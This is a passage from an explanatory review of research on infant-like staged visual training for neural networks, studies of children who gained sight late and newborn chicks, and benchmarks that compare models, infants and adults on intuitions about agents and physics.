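| A random 20% blurred throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| Share of blurred pictures shrinks over time | 6.3% | 20.3% |
| Blurred first, no replay | 20.2% | 23.5% |
| Sharp first, blurred last | 15.0% | 36.0% |

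Blurring a random 20% of the pictures, in no set order, produced about 94% of the improvement on corrupted pictures. Raj and Gandhi credit the early blur for the remaining 0.4 points, but their own results vary by more than that. In another of their comparisons, the same schedule averaged 18.8% over three runs with the same kind of network. The staged network also saw more blurred pictures overall, about 36% compared with 20%.

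The purest test of blur-first training is the version without replay, which trained for 20 passes on heavily blurred pictures and then 180 on sharp ones. It made nearly four times as many errors as ordinary training on clean pictures, and only slightly fewer on corrupted ones. This fits Achille's warning better than Vogelsang's hypothesis. Raj and Gandhi attribute this result to forgetting, but forgetting the blurred phase doesn't explain why the network did so badly on sharp pictures after 180 passes on them.

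The poor result for the reversed order is weak evidence about the effect of order. That schedule spent 160 passes on the heaviest blur, compared with only 13 in the infant-like schedule. It also ended with blurred pictures, just before a test on sharp ones. Any reversed schedule ends this way, so a shuffled one is usually a fairer control.

Blur-first training reduced accuracy on clean pictures more when the pictures were larger. With the image network ResNet-50 and 100 categories from ImageNet, it cut errors on corrupted pictures from 51.9% to 49.0% but raised errors on clean ones from 11.0% to 16.0%. On CIFAR-10, it also made the network worse at handling changes in brightness and contrast. It worked well with some other methods of varying the training pictures. For example, adding it to RandAugment reduced errors on corrupted pictures from 18.8% to 14.6%.

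### Colour, blur and continuity without labels

Raj and Gandhi's networks learned from labels, which infants don't have. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, applied staged input to self-supervised networks. Their training method, CATDiet, combines three parts over 30 passes through the data:

- **Colour.** In five stages, the pictures go from between 20% and 36% of their normal colour to between 84% and 100%.
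- **Acuity.** Heavy blur lasts ten passes, then three lighter levels follow, and the last five passes use sharp pictures.
- **Temporal continuity.** The network learns to give similar codes to neighbouring frames of a video, which usually show the same object from a slightly different angle.

Only colour and acuity involve an order. Continuity is a learning signal that stays the same throughout.

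The first experiments used videos that circle single objects, such as cups and toy trains. The researchers scored errors on corrupted pictures relative to AlexNet, a network from 2012, so that 100 means as many errors as AlexNet makes. With the colour stages alone, the score was 84.8 in the infant-like order, 87.3 when shuffled and 94.1 in reverse, compared with 90.8 for full colour throughout. Including pale pictures therefore lowered the score by 3.5 points, and putting the stages in the infant-like order lowered it by another 2.5. All three parts together lowered the score to 72.0.

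A longer version, CombDiet, uses CATDiet for the first 30 passes and standard training for the next 70, while keeping the continuity signal. Cai and colleagues trained it on about 35,000 frames from one SAYCam child and compared it with two alternatives. One shuffled the stages of the first phase, and the other used standard training throughout. They tried two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and DINO, each with two network designs. The table gives the results for SimCLR with a ResNet and for DINO with a vision transformer, as staged / shuffled / standard:

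| Test | SimCLR | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the child's video | 63.0% / 56.3% / 54.9% | 55.1% / 52.4% / 54.6% |
| The same, corrupted (error score) | 77.1 / 86.4 / 85.7 | 76.0 / 81.0 / 79.6 |
| ImageNet photographs | 74.6% / 72.4% / 75.2% | 66.1% / 62.6% / 68.0% |
| The same, corrupted (error score) | 64.8 / 73.2 / 71.3 | 70.3 / 77.5 / 70.2 |
| Shape bias | 45% / 34% / 41% | 19% / 10% / 19% |
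| Silhouettes, three categories | 41% / 51% / 54% | 62% / 33% / 51% |
| Which of two things is nearer | 68.6% / 61.8% / 63.9% | 78.9% / 75.8% / 74.5% |

Staged training beat shuffled training in every comparison except silhouettes with SimCLR. Shuffled training was usually no better than standard training, so adding degraded pictures in random order helped little in this study, unlike in Raj and Gandhi's. One reason may be that standard training already included random changes to the pictures.

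The benefit over standard training is less consistent. With SimCLR, the staged network did much better on the child's own objects but much worse on silhouettes. With DINO and the vision transformer, staged and standard training scored nearly the same in several tests. With DINO and a ResNet, staged training was clearly better on the child's objects (59.9% against 52.6%), but standard training did better when the researchers switched to video of 50 kinds of object (85.0% against 80.1%). The shape-bias figures are not comparable with Lu's, because Cai and colleagues measured them on a different set of pictures.

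Two details make it harder to credit the order of training for the better results. With SimCLR, the researchers also changed the temperature in stages. This setting controls how strongly the network concentrates on telling apart the most similar pictures. The researchers do not say in the article whether the shuffled versions had the same temperature schedule. With DINO, the temperature was fixed and staged training still beat shuffled training, but some of the shuffled runs seem to have broken down. On the 50 kinds of object, the shuffled vision transformer recognised 16.8%, against about 80% for both the others. A gap that large suggests unstable training more than a benefit from following an infant's order.

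Cai and colleagues also see signs of infant-like development. In a simulation of the visual cliff, an experiment in which infants hesitate to crawl onto glass above a drop, the staged network correctly judged which side was nearer and the shuffled one did not. The simulation had only three scenes with two possible answers each, so a network guessing at random would get all three right one time in eight. The researchers conclude from their depth results that infants acquire depth perception after birth, but the fact that a network has to learn depth does not show that infants do too.

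### Contrast may matter more than blur

Lu and colleagues, in Tim Kietzmann's group at Osnabrück, modelled visual development in more detail. They collected measurements of human acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each. As training progresses, the program raises a simulated age and filters the pictures to match vision at that age.

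The contrast filter is the new part. A Fourier transform splits a picture into wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine stripes. The program deletes every pattern whose power falls below

threshold = *P* × *β* × (1 − *C*) / max(*t*/*λ*, 1)

where *P* is the power of the strongest pattern, *t* is the simulated age in months and *C* is human contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers choose *β*, which sets how much a newborn misses, and *λ*, which sets how quickly this improves. If *C* is near zero at birth and *β* is 0.0001, one of the values they tried, the simulated newborn loses everything with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. What remains is mostly the overall layout of the object.

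A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on 1.5 million labelled pictures had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A version that aged four months per pass through the pictures, and so left the immature phase quickly, had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%. At two months per pass, shape bias rose to 0.83 but accuracy fell by 4.3 points. At one month per pass, shape bias was 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old. The four-month version lost no accuracy, but with slower ageing the designer has to choose how much accuracy to give up for a more human-like use of shape.

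The two-month version was also more robust. On badly corrupted pictures, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network for noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate for faults such as heavy compression. Against one kind of attack, which makes small changes to a picture to fool the network, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network.

To see which part of development was responsible, Lu and colleagues let only some of the abilities mature during training:

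| What matured | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Most earlier studies concentrated on blur, but blur by itself did little. It helped with blurred and compressed pictures but hardly at all with noise or bad weather, whereas contrast helped with most kinds of damage. This may be why blur-first experiments have had mixed results. Each condition was run only once, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is too large to dismiss easily.

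The group also tested whether networks could recognize a familiar shape, such as a teapot, formed by the elements of a scene. The one-month version named the shape in 36.2% of pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 15.2% for GPT-4o. The comparison with the two vision-language models is unfair because their instruction, as printed in the article, was only to classify the image, and naming the scene would be a reasonable answer. Both models are also far behind those of late 2026, so we can't tell from this result whether large-scale training has since closed the gap.

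The most useful control for testing whether order matters is one in which Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network saw the same range of degraded pictures in random sequence. Its shape bias was markedly lower than that of the network trained in age order, especially in the middle and later parts of training. Sharp pictures are full of texture, so finishing on them should, if anything, make a network rely less on shape. The usual objection, that the ordered network has an advantage because it finishes on sharp pictures like those in the test, therefore does not apply. The ordered network acquired a strong shape bias by a simulated age of about 20 months and kept it through years of clear vision.

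Raj and Gandhi's random blur worked almost as well as their staged blur, but they measured errors on corrupted pictures. Any practice with degraded input probably reduces those errors, whenever it comes in training. Shape bias depends on which features the network relies on. If the first passes use pictures with little texture, the network has to use shape and may rely less on texture when it appears later, whereas in shuffled training texture is available from the start.

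## Evidence from children who gained sight late and from animals

Experimenters can shuffle or reverse the order of a network's training, but they can't do the same with a child's early life. A typical one-year-old has a more mature brain than a newborn and has also seen far more, so studies of typical infants cannot easily separate the effects of maturation from those of visual experience. Children born with cataracts, which cloud the lenses of the eyes, can help separate them. If surgery comes years late, the child gains fairly clear sight with a much more mature brain but without the usual early visual experience. Researchers have more control with chicks, which they can hatch in darkness and then choose everything the chicks see.

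### Following heads but not eyes

Zohary, Harari and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze following requires early visual experience*, studied 19 Ethiopian children who had cataracts in both eyes from early infancy and had surgery at about age 11. Shimon Ullman, whose group built the gaze-learning program described earlier, was a co-author. The finest stripes the children could make out averaged 1.1 cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of the visual field before surgery and 6.1 afterwards, which was still well below normal. The comparison groups were 11 Israeli children who had cataract surgery within months of birth and 88 children with normal sight, 46 of whom took part in the main experiment.

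In that experiment, the child touches the nose of a face on a screen. Either the eyes or the whole head then turns to one side. In the head version, the actor wears sunglasses, which hide the eyes. A balloon appears 300 milliseconds later, on that side or the other, and the child touches it as quickly as possible. The face's direction doesn't predict where the balloon will appear. If children are still faster when it appears where the face is looking, they are following gaze automatically. The average time saved was:

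| Group | Head turns | Eyes move |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sight | 42 ms | 52 ms |
| Early surgery | 30 ms | 40 ms |
| Late surgery | 60 ms | 1.5 ms |

The late-treated children followed heads as well as anyone else but did not follow eyes at all. Only 15 of them took part, but the gap in the eye condition was very large compared with the variation between children. Poor eyesight is not enough to explain the gap. The children with normal sight saw pictures that were blurrier than any late-treated child's vision after surgery, and every late-treated child had first shown that they could usually detect the eyes moving.

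The problem also went beyond automatic reactions. When the researchers asked ten of the late-treated children to touch the balloon the actor was looking at, all ten did better than chance when the actor's head turned, but only three did when the actor's eyes moved.

### What the gaze model explains

Zohary and colleagues blurred the original program's videos to test whether it could still learn gaze direction from mover events with a cataract patient's sight. Even with blur worse than the children's average before surgery, more than 60% of the events it detected were real contacts between a hand and an object. A neural network that learned from such events could still estimate gaze direction about as accurately as people do. The eyes are not visible in such blurred pictures, so the network must have relied mainly on the head.

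In a second simulation, the researchers trained a network to identify faces and checked whether its internal values could also be used to tell which way a face was looking. After the network was trained on heavily blurred faces, these values gave the correct head direction 88% of the time but the correct eye direction only 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Showing the network sharper pictures without further training raised the figure for eyes to 54%. Further training on sharper pictures, roughly matching the children's sight after surgery, raised it to 72%. The children should therefore have been able to learn to tell eye positions apart once they could see better.

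The model gives a good explanation of why late-treated children follow heads. They could have learned to do this before surgery. Consistent with this, three children tested before their operations already responded strongly to a turning head. But the model does not explain why the children fail to learn about eyes afterwards. They can now see people's eyes, and people still pick things up in front of them, so a program that kept learning from mover events would presumably learn to use the eyes too.

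Zohary and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The internal teaching signal may work only early in life, or it may survive but go unused, perhaps because following heads is usually good enough. Losing the signal after early life could be useful in normal development, because mover events are often wrong, and once a child can recognise hands, contact between a hand and an object is a better signal. The late-treated children also looked at eyes no longer than at the nose and mouth, unlike the children with normal sight. They may therefore miss where the eyes are pointing at the moment of contact, though this way of looking at faces could be a result of not understanding gaze as well as a cause.

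More time might help, since the children had gained their sight only 1.6 years earlier on average. However, the researchers cite a woman who had surgery at 12 and still relied entirely on head direction 20 years later. If their model is right, children whose early sight was too poor to detect mover events should follow neither heads nor eyes after surgery, while children with milder cataracts should follow both.

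Newly sighted people may still be able to learn some cues. Rubio-Fernandez, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following*, showed eight newly sighted people still pictures of a man looking at an object, then videos of him turning towards it, then still pictures again. They did better with the videos, and better with the second set of still pictures than the first. Practice may account for part of that improvement. The result does not conflict with Zohary's, because the cue that helped was a turning head.

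### Understanding what people are doing

Zohary's group later looked at social understanding more broadly. In *Expert-level understanding of social scenes requires early visual experience*, Naveh, Attias and colleagues (2025) studied 28 Ethiopian children who had surgery between the ages of 4 and 15. In the main task, 24 of them judged whether two animated figures were being friendly or aggressive. They saw the scenes as full animations, as single snapshots, or as moving points of light that marked the figures' bodies.

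The late-treated children scored better than chance as a group, but 17 to 18 percentage points below Ethiopian children with normal sight, who again saw blurred versions. In the snapshot and point-light versions, about two-thirds of the late-treated children individually scored no better than chance. Sixteen children repeated the tests 10 to 25 months later and had not improved.

Simpler tests suggested where the difficulty lay. All the children could tell whether two moving figures were facing each other, though slightly less reliably than other children. They were also worse at recognising anger or fear from a person's posture. To tell whether a walking figure made of points of light was heading left or right, they needed an angle of about 9 degrees, compared with about 4 degrees for children with normal sight.

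Cruder judgements about people survive early blindness much better than finer ones. Naveh and colleagues cite findings that late-treated children can tell running from jumping in point-light displays as well as their peers, and that patients recognise human movement as soon as they gain sight. This fits the studies in which newborns are drawn to things that move like animate beings. A rough ability to detect agents may therefore need little or no visual experience, while the finer skills built on it seem to need early practice.

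The children differ from their peers in other ways too, so it is hard to attribute every deficit to the lack of early vision. All of them have nystagmus, an involuntary jerking of the eyes that may make complex scenes harder to follow. Unlike infants, they had already spent years learning about people through speech, sound and touch when they gained sight. The social study had no early-treated group for comparison. It also could not show when the critical period ends, because only two of the children had surgery before the age of eight.

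### Learning that does resume

Children who gain sight through late surgery don't struggle with every visual skill, which suggests that they can still learn from some internal signals. According to research cited by Naveh and colleagues, they learn to tell faces from other things at a normal level within about six months. Vogelsang, Gupta and Vogelsang (2025) found that late-treated children can make some spatial judgements more finely than their basic acuity would suggest, though not as finely as children with normal sight.

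The most relevant example for vision models is learning to separate objects. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* reviews work with children in India who gained sight late. It reports that motion helps them divide a scene into separate objects, and that what they learn from motion later helps them with still pictures. Li's networks similarly learned to separate objects in photographs after training on groups of pixels that moved together. The motion signal, unlike the one for eye gaze, apparently still works in late childhood, so a single critical period for all self-supervised visual learning seems unlikely.

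### Colour that comes too soon

Children who gain sight late also skip the newborn's period of weak colour vision, because their retinas have matured by the time of surgery. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, tested ten such children months or years after their operations. The children recognised objects much less well when pictures had no colour, while children of the same age with normal sight showed no such drop. The researchers proposed that weak colour vision early in life forces infants to rely on differences in brightness, and that they keep doing so once they see colour well.

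The researchers tested the idea with AlexNet, and MIT News describes the main results in *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*. A network trained on grey pictures before colour ones recognised both kinds well and also coped with altered colours. A network trained only on colour pictures, like the late-treated children, did poorly on grey ones. A third network, trained on colour pictures before grey ones, also did worse on grey pictures than the grey-first network.

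That last comparison is better evidence that order matters than many of the reversed schedules in earlier experiments. The colour-first network had finished its training on grey pictures, which should have helped it on a grey test, yet it still did worse. The group trained four networks, the fourth on grey pictures throughout, according to The Hindu's *Brains that don't see in greyscale first over-rely on colours*. None of them was trained on grey and colour pictures in random order, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from variety alone. *Biomimetic-inspired resilient learning*, by Munshi, Jang and colleagues, found a similar benefit from grey-first training in face recognition, but the comparison it describes is with training entirely in colour.

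The finding about the children, which the networks were supposed to explain, is now in dispute. Some of the children with normal sight scored at or near 100%, which leaves little room for colour to make a visible difference. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, therefore reanalysed the data using log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

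where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. A fall from 95% to 90% is a drop of 0.75 on this scale, because the odds of being right fall from 19 to 1 to 9 to 1. A fall from 50% to 45% is a drop of only 0.20. On this scale, the loss of colour affected both groups about equally. Depending on the assumptions, the data were between 3 and 33 times as probable under a model with no difference between the groups as under a model with one.

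The outcome depends on the choice of scale. Henrik Singmann, a referee for Wallis and Martin's article, reproduced both results and did not think either scale was clearly right. A harder test, on which children with normal sight also made many mistakes, would be more informative. It would also need to control for acuity. In *COLOR VISION UNDER BLUR*, a 2026 preprint, people with normal sight recognised objects equally well with and without colour in sharp pictures, but colour gave them a modest advantage in very blurred ones. Late-treated children might therefore rely on colour because they still see less detail, whatever their early experience. This weakens the case that the results from the networks explain something about human development, though it does not affect the results themselves.

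### Chicks that grow up with one object

Newly hatched chicks can walk almost at once and will imprint on a moving object, treating it as a parent and trying to stay near it. An experimenter can therefore test what a chick recognises by seeing which of two screens it approaches. In 2013, Justin Wood reported that chicks raised with a single virtual object, seen from a narrow range of angles, could recognise it from 11 other ranges of angles. He concluded that the machinery for recognising objects is inherent in the newborn brain.

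His group has since revised that conclusion. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber and moved a camera around it roughly as a chick might move. They trained self-supervised networks on the pictures, then tested whether a simple classifier could use the networks' codes to tell the familiar object from a new one at an unfamiliar angle.

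Five training methods scored between 69% and 83%, where guessing would give 50%. Architecture accounted for some of this, since an untrained network with 34 layers already scored 76%. A network with only four layers gave the clearest evidence of learning, scoring 53% before training and 77% after learning to give similar codes to views close together in time. Vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images, also learned the task. Most of the networks that learned from timing did well and badly at the same angles as the chicks.

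The classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, which no chick receives. Pandey and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, in which the network was trained on pictures of only one object and then had to reconstruct pictures of both. Four of the five networks made smaller errors on the familiar object, so they had learned something about it without labels. However, the networks received their pictures passively, whereas a chick chooses where to go and look. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) sets the same task for virtual agents that have to move around the chamber.

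Object recognition in chicks still depends on what they see. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks learned to recognise objects with ordinary surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Together, these results can be explained without assuming that chicks hatch with features for recognising particular shapes, since a general ability to learn from successive views may be enough.

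### Objects that change places out of sight

Object permanence looks different. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Tomer Ullman, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues raised eight chicks in a virtual room where nothing ever hid the single object. In the test, two screens rose from the floor and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object during the first minute. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it out of sight to one side, and seven of the eight succeeded.

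The second experiment gave four chicks evidence against object permanence. For four days, they watched an object go behind one screen and always come out from behind another, without visibly moving between the two. They saw this thousands of times and never saw the object behave normally. Four other chicks always saw it come back out from behind the screen it had gone behind. When the researchers then left the object hidden, all eight chicks went to the screen where it had disappeared.

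Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence. Each experiment used only eight chicks, though each chick gave hundreds of trials in the first. The second experiment may have a simpler explanation, since a chick could succeed just by going to where it last saw the object. That rule fails in the version with the moving screen, because the object was last visible in the middle of the room, but a chick could instead follow whichever screen had covered the object. The results still show that chicks search sensibly for hidden objects without having learned to do so from seeing things disappear and return.

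Unlike the chicks, which resisted the evidence, a network trained to predict the next frame in the unnatural world would presumably learn that objects swap screens, because both worlds were equally predictable. If chicks have a fixed expectation of permanence, the closest equivalent in a model is a constraint that training cannot remove, such as PLATO's separate slot for each object. Such a constraint would help where objects persist, but it would also prevent the model from correcting the assumption if it were wrong.

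Even this expectation depends partly on experience. The same group reports that chicks develop weaker object permanence if they grow up with an object that visibly jumps from place to place. Chicks may also learn the expectation before hatching, when waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. An expectation learned this way would still count as innate under Spelke's definition.

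It is uncertain how far any of this applies to human infants. A chick has to find and follow its mother almost immediately, so evolution may have prepared it more fully than a baby that cannot crawl for months. Queen Mary University of London's *Chicks prove vision and touch linked at birth* reports that newly hatched chicks recognise by sight objects that they have only touched. Pandey and colleagues propose training a vision model first on simulated retinal waves, then on the chick's views, to see whether the first stage gives it any of the skills that chicks have at hatching.

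## Giving models, infants and adults the same tests

The virtual copy of the chicks' chamber let researchers give a chick and a network the same task. Others have done this for human infants, with animations simple enough for a baby to watch and numerous enough to train a network on. These tests can show whether a model behaves like a person, which is separate from how well it performs. A model may score higher than infants overall and still fail tests that they pass, or it may learn the same things in a different order.

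### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned infant experiments on agents into short, silent animations. Each one shows a room from above. The agent is a plain shape with no eyes or limbs, and it moves to other shapes, which are the objects. The viewer watches eight videos in which the agent behaves consistently, then a test video with one of two outcomes. The table gives the six tasks in the form that infants saw, with their results:

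| Task | What the agent does at first | Outcome meant to be more surprising | Did infants look longer at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | Goes to the other object, which is now in the old place | Yes |
| New agent | Chooses the same object wherever it is | The familiar agent, not a newcomer, chooses the other object | No |
| Blocked goal | Chooses the same object wherever it is | Chooses the other object although its usual one is within reach | No |
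| Efficient agent | Takes the shortest way round a barrier | Takes the old path after the barrier has gone or moved | Yes |
| Inefficient agent | Takes detours with nothing in the way | Keeps taking detours in a changed room | No |
| Tool use | Fetches a key to remove a barrier, then goes to the object | Fetches the key when no barrier blocks the object | No |

The infant results come from *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested 11-month-olds over Zoom, first giving 26 infants the preference and efficient-agent tasks. They then used all six tasks with 58 infants, 47 to 49 per task. Infants succeeded on the preference and efficient-agent tasks both times.

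The preference result is statistically fragile. If infants had no preference, a difference at least this large would occur 4.0% of the time in the first experiment and 4.9% in the second, just under the usual 5% limit. But the result agrees with Woodward's original finding, and it suggests that infants can attribute a goal to a faceless shape seen from above.

The other four results don't show that infants lack the abilities tested, since infants have passed similar tests with richer displays. The newcomer, for example, appeared only in the outcome that was supposed to be unsurprising, so infants may have looked at it because it was new. The infants also had no experience of the key as a tool.

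Stojnić and colleagues gave the same videos to three neural networks. Two predicted the agent's next move and one predicted the next frame. Surprise was measured as the largest prediction error at any step. The networks had trained on thousands of background videos that showed the elements of the tests in other combinations. For instance, agents in the training videos crossed the room to a single object or chose between two objects beside them, but never crossed the room to choose between two.

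On the preference task, one network usually predicted that the agent would return to the old place. It gave the intended answer in only 26% of pairs on the full benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. The other two networks scored close to 50%, and Gandhi and colleagues found that they tended to predict a move to whichever object was closer. All three did very well on the efficient-agent task.

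Across the six tasks, the networks' pattern of surprise differed from the infants' by 0.30 to 0.49 on a standardised scale. A hypothetical model with no expectations would have differed by 0.14. This comparison favours a model with no expectations because the infants' preferences were small. A model that confidently gave the intended answer on every task would probably also have differed noticeably from the infants.

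### Two later models for the same videos

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, took the opposite approach and built in the concept of an agent with goals. Their model represents each agent as having preferences among objects and some degree of efficiency, and it estimates both from the eight familiarisation videos. For example, if the model starts as though each of two objects had already been chosen once, then after eight choices of the blue object it estimates a 9 in 10 probability that the agent will choose blue again.

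The model calculates how likely the agent is to make each possible move:

probability of a move ∝ exp(*β* × *Q*)

Here *Q* is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that move, and *β* is the agent's efficiency. Suppose each step has a cost of 1, and the agent can choose between a move that leads to a 5-step path and one that leads to a 6-step path. The agent takes the shorter path 95% of the time if *β* is 3 and 73% of the time if *β* is 1. If *β* is zero, it moves at random.

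During the test video, the model measures how much it revises its estimate of the agent's goal, how much it revises its estimate of the agent's efficiency, and how improbable the agent's least expected step was. It converts each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three, so an event that is very surprising by any one measure gets a low overall plausibility.

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, trained a small transformer on the background videos instead. It had no built-in concept of a goal. To save computation, it processed only the three patches that changed most in each frame. That restriction also directed it to the agent, since almost nothing else in these rooms moves, so the design contained a helpful assumption about where to look. The scores on the full benchmark were:

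| Task | Three original networks | Transformer | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3% to 48.3% | 82.1% | 99.7% |
| New agent | 48.2% to 50.3% | 49.1% | 99.2% |
| Blocked goal | 74.0% to 81.6% | 89.8% | 99.7% |
| Efficient agent | 95.3% to 99.5% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Inefficient agent | 50.1% to 73.8% | 29.5% | 96.6% |
| Tool use | 67.0% to 79.9% | 92.6% | 98.5% |

The Bayesian model's near-perfect scores show that its assumptions are sufficient for the benchmark. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the exact position of everything in the room, along with rules for how agents move, how keys open locks and what happens when a goal is out of reach. It therefore had little to learn beyond each agent's habits, and it didn't have to interpret images. The researchers acknowledge that such models get harder to design as scenes and goals become more realistic.

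The transformer's 82.1% on the preference task is the more relevant result for vision models. It suggests that a network can learn from video to predict movement towards objects rather than places, without being taught about agents first. The transformer's high score for tool use is less convincing. Hein and Diepold found that it predicted the agent's first step would land at least partly on the key in 47% of cases, although the key was usually far away. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish even when nobody had used the key. In the background videos, the key was always next to the agent and the barrier was always gone by the end, and the network had learned these patterns instead of what the key does.

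Another problem is that the benchmark scores models against its designers' intended answers, which do not always match infants' responses. On the inefficient-agent task in the full benchmark, the intended answer is that a detour is more surprising from an agent that used to be efficient than from one that never was. The transformer's score of 29.5% therefore counts as a failure. But infants showed no clear sign of treating the two kinds of agent differently, so Hein and Diepold consider the transformer closer to infants here than a high-scoring model would be. The Bayesian model also gives clear answers on four tasks where infants gave none.

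### Adults and large models on the Woodward test

Treger and Ullman, whose training experiments taught a network about animacy, also gave a version of the Woodward test to 200 adults and to eight existing vision-language models that had no special training for it. They made 100 videos with animate actors and 100 with inanimate ones, and each adult watched one video.

In the animate videos, an actor such as a girl or a dog enters from the bottom of the screen and moves to one of two objects at the top. After a grey screen, the objects reappear in swapped positions. The viewer then chooses whether a picture of the actor at the same object or one of it at the same place is more likely to come next. In the inanimate videos, a swinging pendulum hits something like a ball and pushes it towards one of the objects. The correct answer is the same object for an animate actor and the same place for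 an inanimate one.

The models received up to ten frames from each video, followed by the two pictures. The last column in this table is not in the article. It shows how much more often each group or model chose "same object" for animate actors than for inanimate ones:

| | Animate: correct | Inanimate: correct | Difference in "same object" choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% | 56 points |
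| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | −12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | −5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 42 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | −3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 73 |

On animate actors, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus scored above the adults and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below them, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The other five models did significantly worse than the adults.

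The models could nearly always tell animate actors from inanimate ones, so Treger and Ullman conclude that most of them did not infer from this that an animate actor will pursue its object. They write that six of the eight models scored between 35% and 53% on animate actors, but their table shows only five in that range. The next lowest score is Gemini 3.1 Pro's 63%.

Their conclusion fits the four models whose choices hardly depended on the kind of actor, or depended on it in the wrong direction, but it fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well. That model scored only 37% on animate actors because it usually predicted a return to the same place, but it did so much less often for animate actors (63%) than for inanimate ones (94%). It apparently distinguished between the two kinds of video but still predicted the same place too often. In every family, only the stronger model made this distinction. In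 three of the four families, the stronger model was also clearly from a later generation.

The pendulum makes it hard to tell what these models were responding to. It appears only in the inanimate videos and gives a physical reason for the ball to go the same way again, so a model could answer correctly by predicting another push, without using any general concept of animacy. Videos of an inanimate actor with no visible pendulum, or an animate actor beside an unused pendulum, would separate the two explanations.

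The adults' scores also make it less clear what counts as a correct answer. A quarter of the adults expected the girl or dog to return to the same place, so a model that scored 75% would be more like them than one with a perfect score. Because only one adult saw each video, nobody can tell whether adults and models made mistakes on the same videos. Even if both scored 75%, they could disagree on up to half of the videos.

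A comparison with infants is even less exact. Treger and Ullman note that infants of six to nine months reached about 75% in a similar test, but researchers inferred the infants' expectations from how long they looked after the event, while the models had to choose what would happen next. Those measures can disagree even in the same infant. *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes* used a version of the Woodward test in which the agent passed behind a round cover and came out beside one of two objects. The researchers recorded where infants looked before the agent reappeared and how long they looked afterwards, and found a dissociation between the two. A network's prediction error is closer to looking time, while a choice between two possible next pictures is closer to predictive gaze.

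### Whether models learn in the same order

If infants and networks found the same things hard for the same reasons, they might also learn them in the same order. Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023) tested this in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, using a network that learns to predict simulated video. They chose three kinds of event that psychologists have described infants as coming to understand in stages. For support, three-month-olds seem to think that a block will stay up if it touches another block at all. By about five months they expect it to stay up only if it is on top, by six and a half months only if enough of it overlaps the block below, and by twelve and a half months they also take the blocks' shapes into account.

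The researchers tried two ways of imitating development. One was to test the same network repeatedly as its training progressed. The other was to compare fully trained networks of increasing complexity, which they controlled through *β* in the training objective (unrelated to the *β* for an agent's efficiency):

loss = reconstruction error + *β* × revision

The revision term measures how far each new frame moves the network's hidden state from the state it had predicted. A high *β* penalizes these changes heavily, so the network keeps less detail. Lowering *β* gives it more capacity, which represents a child's growing ability to hold a complex idea.

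Neither method reproduced the infants' sequence. The network learned three of the four support rules at about the same rate, and its second-best score was on the shape rule, which infants learn last. For objects passing behind screens, it also learned three rules at about the same time, whereas infants learn them one after another between two and a half and three and a half months of age.

The collision results are the most informative because infants go through a stage of getting collisions wrong. At about eight months, they judge that a tall object will not move when something hits it. The network never made this mistake. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that infants develop this bias once they start to move around, because most of the tall things they meet are walls and furniture. The network was trained only on simulated collisions, which would not have taught it the bias. The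 difference may therefore be due more to its training videos than to how it learns.

An earlier study by Binz and Dominik Endres found an order that did match infants', for both support and screens. Their networks were simpler and were given still, two-dimensional scenes, with labels for whether a block was stable or an object was visible. The two studies also controlled complexity in different ways. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues don't know which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

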